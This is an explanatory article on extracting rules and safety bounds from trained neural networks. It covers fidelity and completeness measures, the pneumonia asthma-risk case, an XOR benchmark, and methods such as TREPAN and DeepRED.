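# Extracting the rules and safety bounds that a trained neural network has learned

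## What an extracted rule is and how it is judged

Rule extraction produces rules that describe how a trained neural network behaves. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts, example by example, until most of the outputs are right. Nobody writes down the conditions under which the trained network will give one answer rather than another. Engineers design conventional safety-critical software from written requirements and can check the code against them. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) points out that neural networks learn only from examples and often have no such requirements. Since 1988, researchers have tried to recover the missing rules from the networks themselves, at first from small medical diagnosis networks and recently from models that match images to captions.

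### What a feedforward network computes

Most of this literature deals with feedforward networks. Numbers enter at one end, pass through a series of layers and come out at the other. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant known as the bias, and puts the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. In symbols, unit i computes

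aᵢ = f( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ + bᵢ )

where the aⱼ are the activations of the layer before, the wᵢⱼ are the weights and bᵢ is the bias. In the 1990s f was usually a smooth S-shaped curve that squeezed the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Many current networks use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes on a positive sum unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. A network that sorts inputs into classes typically has one output unit per class, and its answer is the class whose unit has the highest activation. Training changes the weights and biases and leaves the rest alone.

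A network's weights and biases fix every rule it follows, but only implicitly, as Corbett-Clark (1998) observed of the boundaries between classes in *Explanation from Neural Networks*. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) explains why it is hard to read the rules from these parameters. Even in the 1990s, a typical network had hundreds or thousands of them. In a network with hidden layers, the ones between input and output, the effect of one input can depend on the values of the others, so nobody can judge an input in isolation. Hidden units also tend to represent concepts jointly. A concept that means something to a person may correspond to a pattern of activation across many units, each of which contributes to many other concepts.

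Craven gives an example small enough to work out by hand. It has five true-or-false inputs, x1 to x5, and one output unit with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. True counts as 1 and false as 0, and the output is 1 when the total exceeds zero. Suppose that x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false. The total is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. Input x4 has no weight and x3 can only add to the total, so the output is 1 whatever values those two take. That is a rule. Drop the condition on x5 and the rule fails, because the total can now sink to −3. Craven lists three rules of this kind, each sufficient for an output of 1:

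- x1 and x2 and x3
- x1 and x2 and not x5
- x1 and x3 and not x5

The rules simplify to a single condition, that x1 holds along with at least two of "x2", "x3" and "not x5". They cover 8 of the 32 possible inputs, and the output is 0 for the other 24.

### Rules and safety bounds

A rule is a statement that whenever an input meets one condition, the network's output meets another. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, writes this as φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where N(x) is the network's output for input x, φ concerns only the input and ψ only the output. The rule holds if it is true for every x. A single input that meets φ but whose output violates ψ is a counterexample and refutes the rule. The rule's support is the number or share of inputs that meet φ.

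Conditions come in several forms. A network might receive a car's speed, the distance to the nearest obstacle and whether the road is wet, and output "brake", "hold" or "accelerate".

| Form | What the condition contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interval (propositional) | Ranges on single inputs, joined by "and", "or" and "not" | If speed is above 80 km/h and distance is below 50 m, the output is "brake" |
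| Linear inequality (oblique) | Weighted sums of several inputs | If distance in metres minus 0.6 times speed is below 0, the output is "brake" |
| M-of-N | A count of how many conditions on a list hold | If at least 2 of these 3 hold (speed above 80 km/h, distance below 50 m, wet road), the output is "brake" |
| Fuzzy | Words of degree | If speed is high and distance is short, the output is "brake" |

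Wurm shows that interval rules are a special case of linear rules, and linear rules a special case of M-of-N rules. Translating in the other direction makes the rule set longer. For example, a 5-of-10 rule becomes 252 plain "and" rules. M-of-N rules also suit networks well because a single unit can compute one directly. A unit with three equal positive weights p and a bias of −1.5p computes "at least 2 of 3", according to Alexander and Mozer's formula in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*. Fuzzy rules are harder to handle because they are neither true nor false until someone defines terms like "high". Wurm avoids this problem by reading them as claims about the direction in which the network's output changes. The example in the table then means that raising the speed and shortening the distance never lowers the network's score for "brake".

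A safety bound is a region of inputs and an output that the network always gives, or never gives, in that region. For example, "above 80 km/h and within 50 m of an obstacle, the network never outputs 'accelerate'." A safety bound is therefore a kind of rule, and needs the same kind of evidence as any other rule.

An extracted rule describes what the network does, which may not be safe. For example, "brake if the distance is below 3 metres, otherwise hold" could be an exact description of a network that drives a car dangerously. Judging whether a rule is safe requires a separate standard, such as a traffic code or a clinical guideline, that specifies what the output should be. Where no such standard exists, extraction can supply a draft, and Gopinath and colleagues describe their rules as likely specifications of the model. But such a draft records the network's existing behaviour, including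 its faults, so somebody still has to decide whether to accept it.

### Pedagogical, decompositional and eclectic methods

The field's vocabulary comes from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995), and *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) later refined it. The scheme classifies methods by the form of their rules, the quality of the rules, the amount of computation needed, the requirements placed on the network or its training, and translucency, which is how far the method examines the network's internals. The three class names still in use are based on translucency.

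A pedagogical method uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. It feeds inputs in, records the outputs and looks for rules that connect the two. Craven notes that n true-or-false inputs allow 3ⁿ possible "and" conditions, because each input can appear as true, as false or not at all. Five inputs give 243 conditions and twenty give about 3.5 billion, so pedagogical methods search selectively or learn from a sample. The choice of sample can affect the rules' accuracy. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) used an evolutionary search to find rule sets that agreed with a network. When they replaced the original data with random inputs, the rules became less accurate on real cases. In one breast cancer experiment, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 82.4%. They suspect that the network's boundaries are wrong in regions where it had few training examples,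 and that the rules reproduced those errors.

A decompositional method works on the network's internal units or layers. The classic version finds rules for each hidden and output unit in terms of the units that feed into it, then chains these rules together. If incoming activations lie between 0 and 1, the sign of a weight shows which way an input pushes a unit, which cuts the number of candidate rules for that unit to 2ⁿ for n inputs, or about a million for twenty. But the method has to treat every unit as either on or off, and its intermediate rules are meaningful only if individual units represent something. Neither assumption holds well in deep networks. Odense (2019) explains in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* that errors in the rules for one layer carry over into the rules for the next. Odense searched the layers of a variety of deep networks for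 M-of-N rules and found that generally only the final layer had rules that were both simple and accurate.

Eclectic methods use the network's weights or architecture to help a rule learner, for instance by using the weights to decide which inputs to consider, but the rules still relate inputs to outputs. In its wider sense, "decompositional" covers these methods too, because they also look inside the network. Craven divided the field the same way, into "global" and "local" methods, but both words have since changed their meaning. A global method now describes the whole network, and a local method explains its decision on a single input. According to *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018), rules for the neighbourhood of one input are more faithful than rules meant to cover all inputs, though they don't describe how the network behaves outside that neighbourhood.

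The fullest history is *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, a systematic review of 89 papers by El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023). They counted 81 distinct methods, 78 global and 3 local. The first appeared in 1988, and many more followed in the 1990s. Work then declined, possibly because interest in neural networks had declined, and revived when interpretability became a concern again. Most of the methods were designed for networks with at most three hidden layers. For deep networks, El Mekkaoui and colleagues favour methods that treat the network as a black box, but warn that these only approximate it and may describe it incompletely or wrongly.

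### How a decision tree is grown

Both pedagogical and decompositional methods often get their rules from a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each path through the tree is a rule, whose condition is the results of the tests along the path joined by "and". A tree that imitates a network is a surrogate model, a simpler model trained to give the same outputs. It learns from the network's outputs, so its training does not require the correct answers.

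The program starts with all the examples and tries every available test. It keeps the test that best separates the classes, splits the examples accordingly, and repeats the process on each part. C4.5, the algorithm that Craven describes, scores tests by means of entropy, a measure of how mixed a set is. If a share pⱼ of the examples in a set S belongs to class j, then

entropy(S) = − Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

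Entropy is 0 when all the examples belong to one class. With two classes it peaks at 1 bit, when the split is even. The information gain of a test T is the amount by which it lowers entropy on average, where S₁, S₂ and so on are the parts into which T divides S:

gain(T) = entropy(S) − Σᵢ (|Sᵢ| / |S|) entropy(Sᵢ)

Craven's five-input network, used here as the teacher, outputs 1 on 8 of the 32 possible inputs, which gives an entropy of 0.811. If the program splits on x1, the 16 inputs where x1 is false all have output 0, so their entropy is 0. The 16 where x1 is true are evenly divided between outputs 0 and 1, so their entropy is 1. The average is 0.5, and the gain is 0.311. Splitting on x2, x3 or x5 gains only 0.062, and splitting on x4 gains nothing. The program therefore puts x1 at the top of the tree and then splits the branch where x1 is true.

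The finished tree matches the network on every input. It has seven end points, three of which give output 1. One of the three paths to them reads "x1 and x2 and not x3 and not x5". The condition on x3 is unnecessary, because the network outputs 1 whenever the other three conditions hold. It appears because the program tested x3 higher up the tree, and a path includes every test leading to its end point. Rules from trees are therefore often narrower than necessary. On real data, C4.5 also stops splitting when too few examples remain and then prunes the tree, because a tree that fits its sample too closely predicts poorly on other data.

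Information gain can also rank inputs by usefulness, so it is one tool for feature selection, which means choosing a subset of the existing input variables. In Craven's network, feature selection would drop x4 first. Feature extraction instead computes new variables, either from the existing ones or from a network's activations.

### Measures of quality

Accuracy is the share of tested inputs on which a model gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which the extracted rules give the same output as the network. The two are easy to confuse, and Kodavanti and colleagues call their measure of fidelity an "accuracy objective". Their results show that the two can differ. In one experiment, they trained a network on the middle 80% of a breast cancer dataset and kept back the cases with extreme values. On new cases from the middle range, the network was always right and the rules were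 right 94.7% of the time, so fidelity was also 94.7%. On the extreme cases, the rules were right 90.9% of the time and the network only 75.9%, so they must have disagreed on at least 15% of those cases.

The paper presents this as a success, and it is one for anyone who wants a better classifier. But the rules describe the network less faithfully on extreme cases than on ordinary ones, so they are less reliable for predicting how the network would treat an unusual patient.

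Overall fidelity can hide this kind of failure. Suppose a rule set agrees with a network on 990 of 1,000 test inputs, so its fidelity is 99%. Suppose also that 20 of the inputs are dangerous, in the sense that a wrong output would hurt someone, and that all 10 disagreements are among those 20. Fidelity is then 100% on the 980 harmless inputs but 50% on the dangerous ones. If the rules disagreed with the network on all 20, overall fidelity would still be 98%. More test data with the same proportion of dangerous inputs would not lower it either. The remedy is to measure fidelity separately in the regions that matter, which someone has to identify beforehand.

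Completeness is the share of inputs that at least one rule covers. A rule set can easily reach 100% by ending with a default rule, which applies to every input the other rules miss. The rule sets in *NeuroRule* all end with one, and it usually assigns the most common class. High completeness may therefore mean only that the default covers rare inputs, some of them perhaps dangerous.

Consistency, as the taxonomy uses the word, is the degree to which rules extracted after separate training sessions make the same predictions. A related problem arises even with a single network. *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (2018) compared rule sets whose fidelity scores lay within 1% of the best and found that, depending on the class and the method, they had on average between 48% and 90% of their rules in common with the set finally chosen. The comparison was strict, since it counted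 a partly matching rule as a mismatch. Even so, rule sets that imitate a network about equally well can give a reader rather different accounts of it. (Wurm uses "consistent" in another sense, for a set of rules that some network could obey all at once.)

Comprehensibility is the hardest of the measures to quantify, so researchers usually count rules or conditions instead. Kodavanti and colleagues added a reward for brevity to their search, and on the breast cancer data the average rule set shrank from 38.6 conditions to 1.5 with no loss of accuracy. *Bern2Edge* (2026), which extracts rules in order to run them on small devices, reports the average number of conditions per rule alongside fidelity and coverage. These counts measure length, but they don't show whether a doctor who has read the rules can predict what the network will do with the next patient.

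Fidelity and comprehensibility often conflict. Extracted rules can match a network exactly, as Craven's three rules do, and as the complete rule list from *NN2Rules* (2022) does by construction. But an exact list may be too long to read. *NN2Rules* also offers a shorter list that is easier to understand but has lower fidelity. Odense argues more generally that rules can nearly always represent a network as closely as one likes, but the result may be no easier to interpret than the network was. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) claims that training a network first and extracting rules afterwards leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap", and proposes training networks that can be read directly as logical formulas instead. That claim is too strong in general, because Craven's rules and the complete *NN2Rules* list have no such gap.

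### Three grades of evidence

Rules also differ in how strong the evidence for them is. The weakest evidence is that the rule fits the data it was tested on. Stronger evidence is a statistical bound on how often the rule can fail on inputs drawn from the same source. The strongest is a proof that the rule holds for every input that meets its condition.

Results from *Prophecy*, a tool for extracting rules about a network's activations, show how weak the lowest grade can be. The tool runs a network on training examples, records the activations in one layer, grows a decision tree on them, and keeps as rules only the paths with no exceptions in the training data. Gopinath and colleagues then tested the rules on new data. For a network that reads handwritten digits, a rule for the digit 2 had a precision of 94.66%, meaning that its conclusion held for that share of the new images that met its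 condition. A rule for the digit 5 scored 100%. They also used the tool to look for rules that predict the mistakes of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They had fewer than 500 images, with 263,168 activations for each. One rule with no exceptions in the training data, supported by 21 images, had a precision of 36% on new images.

A score on fresh data becomes a statistical guarantee once someone states the sample size, the confidence level and the source of the inputs. If a rule passes n independent random tests without a failure, its true failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, so a thousand clean tests put the limit at 0.3%. That limit applies to inputs from the source as a whole, and the failure rate on a rare kind of input could be much higher. If 2% of inputs are dangerous, a thousand tests will include about 20 of them, and 20 clean tests only show that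 the failure rate among dangerous inputs is below 14%. The guarantee also stops applying if the network later receives inputs from a different source.

Proving a rule removes the need to rely on a sample of inputs. For Craven's network, trying all 32 inputs is enough. When inputs can take any numerical value, the proof comes from a verifier, a program that tries either to prove the rule for every input its condition covers or to find a counterexample, though it can run out of time first. Wurm's result that checking rules of ReLU networks is co-NP-complete suggests that no method will be fast in every case.

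Gopinath and colleagues passed both digit rules to a verifier named Marabou. It proved the rule for 5 in 15 seconds but only partly proved the rule for 2 in 20 minutes. It established that, in the region it examined, the network never scores any of the digits 4 to 9 higher than 2, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. Even the complete proof for 5 covers only a box, which is a set of ranges for pixel values and activations just wide enough to include the training images that support the rule. The proof does not cover images that meet the rule's condition but lie outside the box.

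## Pneumonia risk: the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death

In the mid-1990s, the Cost-Effective HealthCare project trained several kinds of model to predict a pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and safely treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the project decided that they were too risky to use on patients. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), this was because a different model had learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, and the project's researchers assumed that the networks had learned it too.

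### The data and the models

One of the project's datasets covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia who were discharged from, or died in, 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models could use 46 variables, including age, blood tests, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma.

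Caruana and colleagues compare models by their AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one pneumonia dataset, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, scored 0.77. On the 14,199 patients, the gap was only about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues compared models on those patients by the share of deaths among the patients each model predicted would survive, and found all eight models within 1% of each other over the range they examined. Giving up the networks therefore reduced accuracy much more on one dataset than on the other.

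Every patient in the larger dataset had received hospital care, so a model trained on it can learn who is likely to die in hospital. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), who worked on the project's rule learner, recognised in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that using such a model to send people home assumes that patients at low risk in hospital would be no more likely to die at home. One of their rule sets labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk, and 15 of them died, which met the clinicians' target of about 1%. But the other 1,506 had survived with hospital care, and the test could not show how many would have survived without it.

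### Where the asthma rule came from

Caruana and colleagues write the rule as HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x). It surprised the researchers, because doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that when he asked the project's doctors, they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals probably admitted most of them at once, some directly to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

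Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients would die at home but only 5% die in intensive care, and that 11% of other patients die with ordinary hospital care. If every asthmatic patient goes to intensive care, the recorded death rate is 5% for asthmatics and 11% for everyone else. A model that reproduces these rates is accurate, but a hospital that used it to choose whom to send home would choose asthmatic patients first, raising their death rate from 5% to 20%.

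The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it. They chose that model for the next stage of the project. They knew of ways to correct the networks for asthma, but they worried that they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

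### A pattern in the data and a rule in the network

Nobody extracted the asthma rule from a network. Caruana and colleagues inferred that if the rule learner had found it, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". Caruana was less definite later, using "pretty sure" in the 2017 recollection and "probably" in the slides for *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017).

The inference is plausible, since logistic regression had also found the pattern. But the lower death rate among patients with asthma does not guarantee that the network learned a rule that asthma lowers risk, because such a rule describes how the network's output depends on its inputs. An accurate network would probably give asthmatic patients a lower risk on average. It could do so through other inputs that tend to accompany asthma, such as wheezing, while the asthma input itself had no effect or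 even raised the risk. It could also lower the risk for young asthmatics and raise it for old ones.

The researchers could have tested this by switching the asthma input and holding the others fixed. For a network N and a patient x, the test computes

Δ(x) = N(x with asthma = 1) − N(x with asthma = 0)

If Δ(x) is negative for all 4,352 test patients, the rule "asthma lowers the predicted risk" fits the tested data. One positive value refutes it as a rule for all patients. The test runs the network twice per patient, or 8,704 times in total, and doesn't require access to its weights. A verifier would still have to prove the rule for patients outside the sample.

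Checking a rule for each patient can give a different result from checking only the average. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, ran a test of this kind on a network trained on credit data. The network's output should have fallen as the time since a customer's latest new account increased, but on average it rose. When they varied that input and held the rest fixed, the output rose for 70% of the customers, so the average gave the wrong direction for the other 30%.

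One of the 46 inputs in the pneumonia data is the number of diseases a patient has from a list of ten that includes asthma. Switching only the asthma input therefore makes the count wrong. A careful test would switch asthma once with the count unchanged, to isolate the asthma input, and once with the count adjusted, to describe a patient who could exist.

Tan and colleagues also trained new networks on the 14,199 patients and approximated each network's output by a sum of curves, one per input. To check that the curves described the network and not just the data, they trained a network on blood oxygen and breathing rate divided into bands, then fitted the curves using the original measurements. The curves still showed steps at the edges of the bands, which could only have come from the network. The same method could have shown what a network had learned about asthma.

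### A model with readable terms

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input. Theirs also had terms for pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g converts p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The constant β₀ sets the baseline. A doctor can view each fⱼ as a curve and each fᵢⱼ as a heat map. A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to log odds of about −2.2. A term that contributes +1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and raises that risk to about 23%.

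The training program fits the single-input curves first and then searches the remaining errors for useful pairs. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, giving the model 56 terms in all. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

The additive model's asthma term was negative. Unless asthma also appears in one of the pair terms, having it lowers the log odds of death by the same amount for every patient, so the rule follows directly from the formula. This effectively proves that the additive model follows the rule, but it doesn't test whether the 1990s networks did.

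Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the model's predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues again suspected that the reason was early and aggressive care. Caruana later added heart disease to the list. The rule learner had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease, but Caruana believes that the old networks had learned those patterns too. There is some evidence that different models share such oddities, although it doesn't involve neural networks. *GAM Changer* (2021) reports that a strange pattern in the pneumonia model's age curve also appeared in a random forest and in XGBoost, another method that combines trees.

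Designers can build a neural network to have this readable form. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) describes networks that process each input separately and add up the results, and shows the curves from one trained on intensive care records. According to the paper, the curves do not show why the model learned a pattern or what would happen if doctors intervened.

### Editing, dropping and retraining

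In an additive model, the simplest repair is to set the asthma term to zero or redraw it as positive, which leaves the other terms unchanged. Caruana and colleagues shift every term to average zero over the training patients, so removing one does not bias the predictions overall.

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, edited the pneumonia model with a physician on the team. They set the effect of asthma to zero and called the edit conservative, since one could argue that asthmatics should have a higher risk than others. They also changed the age curve, in which patients over 100 had about the same risk as people 30 years younger. Raising the risk of the oldest patients lowered accuracy by only 0.0004 on a sample of 5,000, which made the effect on that group look negligible. But the edit affected just 28 patients in the sample, and the model now misclassified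 two more of them, both survivors.

Editing a model by hand also gives the editor a lot of power. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try their tool on a loan model. One worried that people could add whatever relationship they wanted. Another thought that retraining the model until it learned the expected trends would be more objective.

Caruana argues that dropping the asthma variable and retraining does not solve the problem, because the new model can rebuild the pattern from correlated variables, and nobody can then see it in an asthma term or correct it there. The disease count makes this unusually easy. Say a linear model adds w to the log odds of death for patients with asthma. If we delete the asthma variable, add w to the weight on the disease count, and subtract w from the weight on each of the other nine diseases, every prediction stays the same, because the changes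 cancel for every disease except asthma. Without the count, inputs such as wheezing and chronic lung disease could still carry part of the pattern.

Zeroing a term in a finished model avoids this because the other terms are not retrained to compensate, but any part of the pattern they already carried remains. A conventional neural network has no separate asthma term to zero, so the repairs that Caruana and colleagues list for it all change the training data. Besides dropping the asthma variable, the researchers could have left out asthmatic patients, but the network would then have had no examples of them. They could also have relabelled all asthmatic patients as deaths to reflect the intensive care they received, but that confuses needing care with dying. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) instead proposes adding a variable. If the new variable is closely correlated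 with asthma and accounts for the lower death rate, the retrained model would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk.

### Is the rule wrong?

Caruana also defends the asthma rule on the grounds that it is true under existing care. An insurer forecasting deaths under that care should keep the rule because it makes the forecast more accurate. The rule becomes dangerous when a hospital uses the forecast to decide who gets that care. The hospital needs the probability that an asthmatic patient dies if sent home, but the records contain only the probability that the patient dies with the usual treatment.

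This defence is sound, and it means that any repair is hard to check. Removing a true pattern tends to make a model less accurate on test patients who received the usual treatment, so a drop in accuracy is not evidence against the edit. Measuring the second probability directly would mean withholding care from some patients, and Caruana and colleagues note that altering care to collect better data is usually unethical. The case that the edited model is safer therefore rests mainly on what doctors know about asthma.

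### Looking for reversed risk factors with language models

Researchers have begun to use language models to search for such patterns. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024), GPT-4 described the pneumonia model's graphs one at a time and looked for surprising patterns in them. For *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models, two of them neural networks, to predict the outcomes of stroke patients, and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. In eight copies the flaw was a reversed risk factor. If drowsiness had raised a patient's log odds by 0.8, for instance, the altered model lowered them by 0.8. The language model GPT-6 Astra had no graphs and could only submit invented patients and read the predictions.

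The language model identified the reversed factor in 21 of 24 runs. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest reversed effect. A short program did better, finding all eight reversals. It calculated the average effect of each of ten established risk factors and reported any that lowered the risk. The language model also raised many false alarms. Of its 113 checkable claims that a factor's effect was reversed, 91 failed when Liu and Yang measured the factor's average effect, although 29 of those 91 were true for at least 5% of patients.

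These conditions were favourable because the planted effects were large, the instructions named the kinds of problem to look for, and the program had a list of factors whose direction doctors already knew. The program would have detected a reversed asthma effect only if someone had put asthma on the list.

Liu and Yang also asked for unexpected relationships in the eight unaltered models and tested them on patients who had joined the stroke trial later. Only 11% of the 601 relationships held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. So a relationship read out of a model can be false of patients, and a model can also lack patterns that are true of them. Testing on later patients helps to remove false relationships, but it would not have caught the asthma rule, which would probably have held as long as hospitals kept giving asthmatic patients the same care.

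## An XOR task: rule extraction from a network whose rule is known

The pneumonia data came with no list of correct rules, so it would have been hard to judge even a successful extraction. Researchers therefore also test their methods on artificial data, for which they choose the rule themselves. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, generated 1,000 points with ten inputs each, every input a random number between 0 and 1. To label a point, they rounded the first two inputs to 0 or 1 and took the XOR ("exclusive or") of the results, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The other eight inputs have no effect on the label. Four rules describe the task completely:

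- If x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5, the label is 0.
- If x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 > 0.5, the label is 1.
- If x1 > 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5, the label is 1.
- If x1 > 0.5 and x2 > 0.5, the label is 0.

They then trained networks with three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units in five runs, holding out a different fifth of the points for testing each time. On average, the networks labelled 96.6% of the test points correctly. Each error is a counterexample to one of the four rules, so the rules that are true of the data don't hold exactly for the networks.

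The four hand-written rules always give the right label, so they agree with a network exactly where the network is right. Their fidelity is therefore also 96.6%. Any extracted rule set with lower fidelity describes the network less well than these four rules do.

### Why a decision tree fails at the first split

About half the points have label 1, so the entropy of the labels is 1 bit. Suppose a tree-growing program splits the points at x1 = 0.5. In each half, x2 is above 0.5 for about half the points, so half the labels are still 1 and the entropy is still 1 bit:

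gain(x1) = 1 − (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = 0

No other threshold on x1 does better. Whatever the value of x1, the label depends on which side of 0.5 x2 falls, and both sides are equally likely. The same holds for x2, and the eight irrelevant inputs gain nothing either. But splitting on x1 and x2 together produces four groups, each with a single label:

gain(x1, x2) = 1 − 4 × (¼ × 0) = 1

A program that tests one input at a time therefore has no basis for choosing x1 over x7. Feature selection that ranks inputs individually by information gain would fail in the same way and could discard the only two inputs that matter.

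In a finite sample the measured gains are never exactly zero, so the program may pick a split by chance and recover later. If it first splits at x1 = 0.2, then x2 fully determines the label of every point below 0.2, and splitting that group on x2 gains one full bit. Above 0.2, splitting on x2 at 0.5 gains 0.046 bits, which is small but no longer zero. A first split on x7 leaves the same problem with fewer points in each group.

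Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used C5.0, the successor to C4.5, as their pedagogical baseline. They trained it on the network's outputs, and it returned only a default rule that gives every point the same label, with a fidelity of 53%. But when Trieu and Son (2026) generated data by the same procedure in *xDNN(ASP)*, an ordinary decision tree from the Weka software labelled 84.4% of the points correctly.

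The settings probably explain much of the difference. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had turned on winnowing, which discards inputs that look unhelpful before growing the tree, and in an XOR task every input looks unhelpful. The 53% is therefore weak evidence against pedagogical methods in general.

### Searching the weights and querying the network

The earliest decompositional methods did not use information gain. Zilke's *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks* describes one of them, the KT method, which LiMin Fu published in the early 1990s. For each unit in the network, KT looks for sets of positively weighted inputs that are enough to switch the unit on, then adds "not" conditions for any negatively weighted inputs that could switch it off again.

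In Craven's five-input network, this is how KT would arrive at the rule "x1 and x2 and not x5".

XOR is no obstacle to this kind of search. A small network can compute the XOR of two true-or-false inputs with two hidden units. Unit h1 is on when at least one input is true, h2 is on when both are, and the output is 1 when h1 is on and h2 is off. KT would find these rules:

- h1 is on if x1 is true, or if x2 is true.
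- h2 is off if x1 is false, or if x2 is false.
- The output is 1 if h1 is on and h2 is off.

A rewriting step then replaces the hidden units with conditions on the inputs. There are two ways to switch h1 on and two ways to keep h2 off, which makes four combinations. Two are impossible because they require the same input to be both true and false. The other two are "x1 and not x2" and "x2 and not x1", which are exactly the conditions for an output of 1.

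KT's drawback is that the number of input sets it may have to consider grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The M-of-N method of Towell and Shavlik (1993) shortens the search by grouping inputs with similar weights and dropping the groups that make no real difference. It then retrains the network under constraints and writes rules of the form "at least 2 of these 3". Because of the retraining, the rules describe a slightly different network from the original.

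Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, objected that methods like KT produce only "and" rules, usually far too many to understand. Their program, TREPAN, builds a decision tree from the network's outputs, without using its weights. An ordinary tree runs short of examples as it gets deeper, because each split divides the ones it has. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that meet all the conditions on the path so far and using the network to label them. In their experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each split.

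TREPAN also chooses which part of the tree to extend next. For each end point n it computes

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at n, and fidelity(n) is the estimated share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. It extends the end point with the highest value, where it can correct the most disagreements. This is a sensible way to raise overall fidelity with a small tree, but it gives low priority to rare inputs, even if the tree is wrong about all of them.

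Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer. The four tasks involved heart disease, two kinds of DNA sequence and votes in Congress. They limited the extracted trees to 15 tests to keep them readable. The trees' fidelity to the networks ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%, and they were more accurate than trees that C4.5 grew directly from the data, though the difference was not statistically significant on one of the DNA tasks. Later researchers used the same approach to extract trees from game-playing networks.

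More queries would not solve TREPAN's problem with the first XOR split, because they would only bring the measured gains closer to their true value of zero. TREPAN can also use M-of-N tests, which it builds by starting with the best single condition and adding others. If it happened to start with "x1 above 0.5", adding "x2 above 0.5" would give the test "at least 1 of these 2", which gains 0.311. But if it started with a condition on x7, adding a condition on x1 or x2 would still gain nothing.

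### Substituting one layer at a time

Zilke's method, DeepRED, extends to deep networks an earlier method that handled only one hidden layer. It works backwards from the output:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record every unit's activation.
2. Grow a tree that predicts the network's answer from the activations in the last hidden layer. One of its rules might be "if unit 4 is above 0.5 and unit 9 is at most 0.6, the output is 1".
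3. Take each test in these rules separately. For "unit 4 is above 0.5", mark each example as true or false, and grow a tree that predicts the mark from the layer before.
4. Repeat until all the tests concern the network's inputs.
5. Replace each test with the rules found for it, write out every combination, and delete contradictions and redundant conditions.

REM-D, which Shams, Dimanov and colleagues applied to breast cancer data in *REM*, follows the same plan but uses C5.0 instead of C4.5. It also saves memory by making each substitution as soon as it has the necessary rules.

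The last step causes trouble because it multiplies the number of rules. If one test has N₁ rules and another has N₂, a rule that contains both tests becomes N₁ × N₂ rules. For example, suppose a network has three hidden layers, a rule about the last one contains two tests, and every test in any layer has three rules of two tests each. The first substitution gives 3 × 3 = 9 rules with four tests each. The second turns each of these into 3⁴ = 81 rules, for a total of 729 rules with eight tests each. The third multiplies that number by 3⁸ = 6,561 and gives 4,782,969 rules. Deleting contradictions and repetitions shortens the list, but the program has to generate it first.

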